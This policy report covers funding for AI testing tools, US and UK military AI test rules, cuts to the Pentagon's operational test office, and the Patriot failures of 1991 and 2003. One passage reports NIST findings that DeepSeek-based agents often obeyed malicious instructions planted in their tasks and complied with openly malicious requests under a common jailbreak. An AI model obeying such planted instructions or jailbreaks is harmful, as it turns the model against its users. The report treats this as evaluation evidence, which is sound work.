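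Inspect also has users elsewhere. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, had its own test software but switched to Inspect for the measurements it published in January 2026. That switch is much better evidence of Inspect's usefulness than a download count. Inspect is for testing language models, though, and would not help test whether a drone's camera works in snow.

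Running an institute costs more than giving a grant. The British institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, and only a small part pays for shared software. An institute's staff can also become attached to methods they invented. Grants to outside researchers partly remedy this. In July 2025 the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Companies that contribute may influence which questions receive attention, as they may in AI Forge.

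Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research is closer to the needs of national security. It was announced in November 2024 with about £8.2 million of initial public money, and its partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the defence ministry's research laboratory, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. Intelligence and defence staff can tell academics which attacks worry them, and could use the results themselves. Much of that use would be secret, so outsiders may never be able to judge the laboratory fairly.

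The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research, gave its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. The programme aimed to combine AI with mathematical models of the world, so that software could check whether an AI system's proposed action was safe. ARIA had planned to spend about £18 million of this on a single organisation that would develop the AI part. In late 2025 it dropped that plan because commercial models were improving quickly, and put more emphasis on the mathematical tools.

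Changing course was sensible if companies were going to build the same AI anyway. ARIA could make the change before it had spent the £18 million, which shows why a funder should release money in stages.

### France, the European Union and China

In France, companies with products to certify had more say. Confiance.ai, a programme with a budget of about €45 million, ran from 2021 to 2024 and brought together manufacturers such as Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales with public research institutes. The companies supplied problems from their own work, including Renault's automatic inspection of welds. Researchers could therefore try their methods on real factory images, and the companies' engineers learned to use those methods.

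This arrangement solves part of the adoption problem, because the future users are involved from the start. It also favours problems that large companies already have. A weld inspection system, for example, has to cope with dust and poor lighting, but not with anyone trying to deceive it. Thales and Safran make military equipment, so some methods may carry over to defence, but an army would still have to pay for tests of how they perform against an enemy.

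Confiance.ai's partners also planned for the programme's end by setting up a successor, the European Trustworthy AI Association, to maintain its methods and open software. Members can share upkeep costs that no single user would pay, as the eight agencies in the scanner example need to do. As with any voluntary arrangement, the weakness is that a company can use the free software without joining. The association is young, and evidence that the tools are in use would come from its members' own factories and aircraft.

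The European Defence Fund has about €8 billion for all kinds of military research and development from 2021 to 2027. The European Commission and member states choose the subjects, and companies and institutes from at least three countries normally have to apply together. One of the first projects it selected, FaRADAI, works on AI for defence that needs little data and resists attack. Participants own the results of their research. This ownership encourages companies to develop the results further. But a test method may then stay inside the group that invented it, and an army in a country outside the group may have to negotiate for access.

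China's National Natural Science Foundation funds a multi-year research plan on AI methods that are explainable and work across many tasks. The plan is for civilian basic research, so it is a poor guide to the tools the Chinese armed forces use. The Emerging Technology Observatory's count of papers showed that Chinese research on AI safety has grown quickly, but paper counts are a weak measure of adoption, in China as elsewhere.

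The main programmes differ most in who sets the problems and who is left with the software:

| Programme | Budget | Who sets the problems | What happens to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge (US) | $40 million, period not stated | Agencies and frontier developers, with DARPA, NSF and CAISSI | Open licences preferred; no published plan for upkeep |
| MURI (US) | $150 million for 20 teams in all sciences | Military research offices | Teams publish; some release software |
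| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $80 million a year | Largely its own staff | Staff maintain Inspect, which is free |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research (UK) | About £8.2 million to start | Security and defence bodies with universities | Partners can use them; much may be secret |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | ARIA's programme director | Research teams build shared mathematical tools |
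| Confiance.ai (France) | About €45 million | Manufacturers and research institutes | A successor association looks after them |
| European Defence Fund | About €8 billion for all defence research and development | European Commission and member states | Participants own them |

### Has anyone counted the users?

In 2015 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, tried to find out how often DARPA's work reached users. It reviewed 150 programmes completed between 2010 and 2014 but could not give a reliable figure because DARPA had defined and recorded the outcomes inconsistently. DARPA may keep better records today, and most of the AI programmes discussed here are too recent for the review to cover.

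In a closer study of ten programmes, the auditors found that technologies were most likely to reach users when a military or commercial customer wanted them and when they were in a field of lasting interest to DARPA. ART and XAITK fit this pattern, since the Pentagon's AI office wanted test software. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of the effect, and demand is easier to recognise once a technology has succeeded.

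Other parts of the Pentagon have had similar trouble. A recent departmental review of its laboratories and research centres found that the usual measures, such as counts of activities and rates of spending, do not capture the overall results of the research. The department is now testing new measures on a small number of organisations, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. It wants measures that outsiders can audit and that don't reward laboratories for volume alone. This work excludes DARPA and university grants, so it won't show whether AI Forge works.

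The best evidence on who should choose the problems comes from small companies that competed for US Air Force funding. In 2018 the Air Force began to let companies propose any product they thought it needed, while still holding competitions on subjects that officials had specified. The economist Sabrina Howell and her colleagues compared companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to attract private investors and later military contracts, while winning one on a specified subject made no clear difference.

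That supports asking developers and universities for ideas, though less so for tools with few buyers. Companies enter open competitions with products they hope to sell, and few would think to offer a library of snowy photographs from one infrared camera. Officials have to specify what they want in such cases.

Funders could collect better evidence of use at little cost, but download counts can be misleading. A server that downloads a fresh copy of a library every hour records 720 downloads in a 30-day month, so 70 such servers produce about 50,000 without any new users. Funders would learn more by asking each test office once a year which tools it had run, on which systems, and whether any result had led it to repair, restrict or reject a system. An agency could publish the totals while keeping the names of the systems secret.

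## Can governments test the systems they buy?

A test office may be unable to use a good tool because it lacks staff who can run it, the right to see the vendor's data, a snowy range to fly over, or the power to delay a purchase. In the United States, these obstacles seem to limit government testing of systems like the drone more than missing science does, but for language-model agents the science is missing too.

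### From the developer's laboratory to the field

Suppose the army orders the drone's image model as custom software. It would normally use the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of Pentagon rules from 2020 that Lugo and Davis (2026) examine in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* The model would then go through four stages:

1. The programme office plans the purchase. It writes strategies for contracting, security and support, and a test strategy that explains how testers will judge each feature.
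2. Contractors and government staff carry out developmental tests on early versions, while faults are still cheap to fix.
3. Government testers run operational tests with ordinary crews.
4. The army fields the first useful version, and the office repeats the cycle for each update.

A commercial chatbot may not go through most of this process. The Pentagon buys access to many such products through department-wide licences, so there may be no programme office to write a test strategy for a particular use.

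The main guidance for the second stage is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It accepts that nobody can test many AI components comprehensively, and recommends involving testers much earlier. They should examine the training data, the model and the complete system, and supplement physical trials with mathematical proofs. They should also check that each requirement can be tested in practice. For example, a requirement that the drone must find 90 per cent of vehicles in snow is of little use if the programme can't obtain enough winter photographs to check it.

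The first edition of the guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI for later editions, so it will help a team testing the drone more than it helps a team testing the agent that summarises intelligence. Test guidance is also generally optional, unlike formal policy.

Weapons face stricter rules. The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. If a system later changes, including through machine learning, testers must check that its safety features still work.

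The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so officials still have to decide how much evidence is enough. It also exempts unarmed platforms, so the drone's image model could fall outside it even if a commander uses the model's labels to choose targets for a missile launched from another platform.

### What the rules leave out

Lugo and Davis tested the software rules on an invented targeting programme. Its AI combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals on a front-line computer with a poor connection, and recommends targets to a person. They worked through the plans that the programme office would have to write, then did the same for a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. If the rules were merely vague, both programmes would run into trouble. The rules were generally adequate for the flight planner but left gaps for the targeting system:

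| Subject | Coverage for the targeting AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The AI-specific advice is in separate documents that an office may overlook |
| Training data | Partial | No minimum standards for recording where data came from, checking labels or tracking versions |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and software |
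| Support in service | Partial | No set drop in performance that triggers retraining or a new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No fixed checkpoint to confirm that operators can supervise and override the system |

The weaknesses outside testing can still make a test useless. Suppose the drone starts to mislabel ambulances after its third update. Without a record of what went into each update, testers may be unable to tell whether the cause was new photographs, poisoned labels or a software error. If the drone's accuracy falls from 93 to 80 per cent over a winter, no rule sets the point at which somebody has to act.

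Lugo and Davis propose a separate AI branch of the pathway. It would require an annex on data and specify what triggers retraining a model or returning to an earlier version. These changes would cost far less than a research programme.

One author, who has experience of defence purchasing, assigned all the study's ratings. Another reader might rate the testing rules "partial" because so much depends on the separate advice. The study also covers only the planning stage of an invented programme. It shows what the rules require of an office, though a capable office may do much more.

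### Testers who arrive too late

The National Academies committee found in 2023 that the US Air Force lacked experts in AI testing, and that nobody below the Air Force secretary and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces could change how both services tested AI. The committee wanted those leaders to put a general or senior civilian in charge of testing, with funding and real authority. At that time the Air Force had not bought modern AI through a standard major programme. Its AI projects were research, demonstrations, prototypes or upgrades to older systems, so improvised testing was less surprising than it would be today.

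The committee also complained that the Pentagon's operational test office had published no department-wide guidance on AI. The department narrowed that gap when it issued a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024 and the guidebook on developmental tests two months later. These documents don't provide the staff needed to apply them, however.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) barely mentions AI but describes the organisations that would have to test it. In nearly half of the eight weapons programmes that the auditors examined closely, officials had not consulted testers when they wrote the acquisition strategy, which determines what the government will ask contractors to deliver. Air Force testers said that getting a contractor's data and digital models had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation.

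If the contract for an AI system gives the army no right to inspect the photographs used to train it, the omission can be hard to fix later. Hiring more testers won't let the army check the photographs for backdoors, and the vendor can charge more for access once the army depends on the model.

Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that testers had no funds of their own for digital tools and relied on individual programmes to pay for them. A manager whose programme is already late therefore has to pay for a tool that may reveal more faults and cause more delay. Several test organisations also struggled to match private-sector salaries for staff with digital skills.

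GAO made 13 recommendations, mainly to involve testers and users earlier and to test in short, repeated cycles. The Pentagon's software rules already required such cycles, but its rules for large weapons programmes and for its main fast-track route did not. The department agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that the delays had several causes, including technical problems that programmes discovered late. In August 2026 members of the armed services committees wrote to Secretary of War Pete Hegseth that the department had not addressed any of the 13 recommendations (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

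### The cut to the independent test office

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons. In May 2025, three months after the AI guidebook appeared, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justifies the cuts by citing an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that made it harder to get weapons to troops quickly. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

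In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a separate audit of the reorganisation, the auditors listed the office's authorised civilian posts:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
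| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts differ, probably because they include different posts. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the cut. The lawmakers' letter gives 126 civilian posts before the cut, which fits the loss of nearly 100 reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Depending on the count, the office lost about 63 to 76 per cent of its civilian posts. It had regained 15 by January 2026.

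The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to almost six, then fell to about four as posts returned. These averages do not reflect the office's loss of expertise. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and it lost some of its secure space for classified work.

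Supporters of the cut can cite GAO's finding that some processes had become more streamlined. The office also gained a technical director. DOT&E's acting head wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had continued to ensure adequate testing and provide independent evaluations. GAO's summary of the audit identifies no weapon that failed in service because of the cut, though such a failure might take years to appear.

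But the auditors concluded that the office could no longer oversee as much or as thoroughly. The lawmakers say that by May 2026 the department had not produced an analysis to justify the cut, and that by the end of July it had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Senator Warren's office has criticized the policy, but anyone can check whether the reports are on the website. Without them, a commander's ally, a taxpayer or a rival vendor may have no independent account of how a weapon performed.

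Schmidt and Guertin, former directors of the office, accept that automation can help a smaller staff. They warn that cutting staff before automated tools are reliable may leave the armed forces with neither. Testers would also have to validate the tools, and Schmidt and Guertin oppose letting an algorithm that nobody can inspect certify a weapon without human judgment.

More staff would not close the gaps in the office's authority. In February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on the Pentagon's main fast-track route for weapons. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in the 2024 financial year to oversee more of them, as Military Times reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff told GAO's auditors they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some tests. GAO suggested that Congress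 consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

### Could better tools replace the missing testers?

Governments could test some of the AI systems they buy, but staff time limits how many. If each system takes six months of one tester's time, an office with ten testers can examine 20 systems a year. A tool that halved the work would raise that to 40, as would hiring ten more testers. At $250,000 each, the new testers would cost $2.5 million a year, so a $12 million tool would cost about as much as employing them for five years, not counting the tool's upkeep. If ten other offices could use the same tool, funding the research to develop it would be better value than hiring.

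Neither choice helps with systems that the office has no right to examine. If 60 systems enter service each year and the office may examine only 15, the other 45 get no independent test, however good the office's tools are. Ten testers could already handle those 15, so the useful reform would be to change the rules on access.

The answer also depends on the system. Testers broadly know how to check whether the drone recognises trucks in snow, but they need photographs, flights, access to the model and permission to report a bad result. For the agent that summarises intelligence, nobody has a good way to measure what it leaves out. Adding testers might only produce more inconclusive tests, so research is worth more in this case.

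### What the new evaluation systems can show

In 2026 the US military requested an evaluation system that would not depend on any one vendor and would test people and AI together. A company that supplied the test could otherwise choose one that suits its own product. Testing people and AI together could show which model leads to more accurate work, which a test of the model alone can't. Suppose model A labels 94 per cent of vehicles correctly and model B only 92 per cent, but analysts reach 90 per cent with A and 95 per cent with B because they notice B's mistakes more easily. The military should then probably buy B. The result would still depend on who takes part, since rested analysts in an office may catch errors that a tired crew would miss.

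NIST's July 2026 evaluation platform grades models on data that developers have not seen, so its scores should be harder to inflate than those of a published benchmark. The platform can help an agency compare general-purpose models in the subjects it covers, but it can't replace a trial with the agency's own documents and staff, because benchmark scores can mispredict how well a model performs at work.

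NIST's AI testing centre has examined particular models in more depth. In August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Access before release lets the centre report a weakness while the developer can still fix it. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer may cooperate less when testing could delay a product.

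One of the centre's most useful public evaluations, from September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks as agents based on American frontier models. An agency choosing a model to read untrusted documents could act on this result. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model also complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

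The Commerce Department presented the DeepSeek evaluation as evidence of American leadership in AI, so it would be valuable for testers in another country to repeat it. They could do so because anyone can download the DeepSeek models. Checking the centre's work on unreleased American models is much harder.

Secrecy is an even bigger obstacle under the 2026 executive order that provides for classified testing of frontier models. Classified tests let government testers use attack methods and details of vulnerable systems that they could never publish. But the tests mainly cover misuse, so a model that passes could still write poor intelligence summaries.

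Critics object that under the order one agency both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. Suppose the agency allows a model to succeed in at most 5 per cent of simulated attacks, and a model that the government wants to use succeeds in 7 per cent. The agency could raise the limit to 8 per cent or drop the hardest attacks without outsiders knowing. Defenders can reply that very few organisations have both the skills and the clearances, and that two sets of testers would cost more. A cheaper safeguard would be to record the limit before the tests begin and have a separate cleared team repeat a sample of them. That team could report to Congress, as DOT&E does on weapons.

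### How Britain does it

The UK Ministry of Defence relies more on the people responsible for a system than on an independent test office. Its main AI rules, published in November 2024 as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, apply to a system from planning to retirement. They make senior officials in each part of the ministry responsible for that part's use of AI, and call for more evidence and closer scrutiny when the risks are greater.

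British defence standards also require a safety case for military equipment, which discourages a project team from treating the drone's good score in the desert as permission to fly it anywhere. Regulators inside the Ministry of Defence, such as the Military Aviation Authority, can check the safety case. Britain has no close equivalent of DOT&E, which must report to Congress.

A safety case can become paperwork that fails to identify real dangers. In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. His criticism led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. A team that already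 trusts its image model could make the same mistake by collecting evidence that supports the model and never looking for conditions in which it fails.

Britain also buys much of its testing capacity. QinetiQ runs many of the Ministry of Defence's test ranges under a long-term contract, which the ministry extended in 2025 by five years for about £1.5 billion. The contract keeps expensive facilities open, but the ministry still needs its own experts to decide what to test and whether to believe the results. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee warned of a shortage of AI skills in British defence.

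### Two Patriot failures

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. British investigators found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery lacked its normal communications with other units. Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

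The Patriot used conventional software, not a trained model, but its crews faced a problem that AI could make more common. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust it. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the enemy launched only a handful of ballistic missiles. With some 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Even a rate of one mistake per million chances would produce two mistakes, on average, in two million. To show that the rate was no higher than that, testers would need about three million trials without a mistake.

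No test programme could have flown three million trials, but smaller tests had already revealed part of the danger. The board noted that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had made sure it was thoroughly repaired. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the Patriot for decades, later wrote that operational tests had also shown the Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft. The army had the evidence it needed to demand changes, so a better testing tool would have added little unless somebody had the authority and the will to insist on a repair before the war.

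In an earlier Patriot failure, by contrast, the tests had not matched the way soldiers used the system. On 25 February 1991 a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but it could not store one tenth exactly in binary, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds on every count. After 100 hours of continuous running, or 3.6 million counts, the error had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

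GAO found that the army had not expected batteries to run for so long without a restart. Israeli users had noticed a loss of accuracy after only eight hours and told the Americans two weeks before the attack. Army officials assumed that other users were not running their batteries for longer than that. They warned that very long running times could cause trouble but did not say how long was too long. Programmers had already corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.
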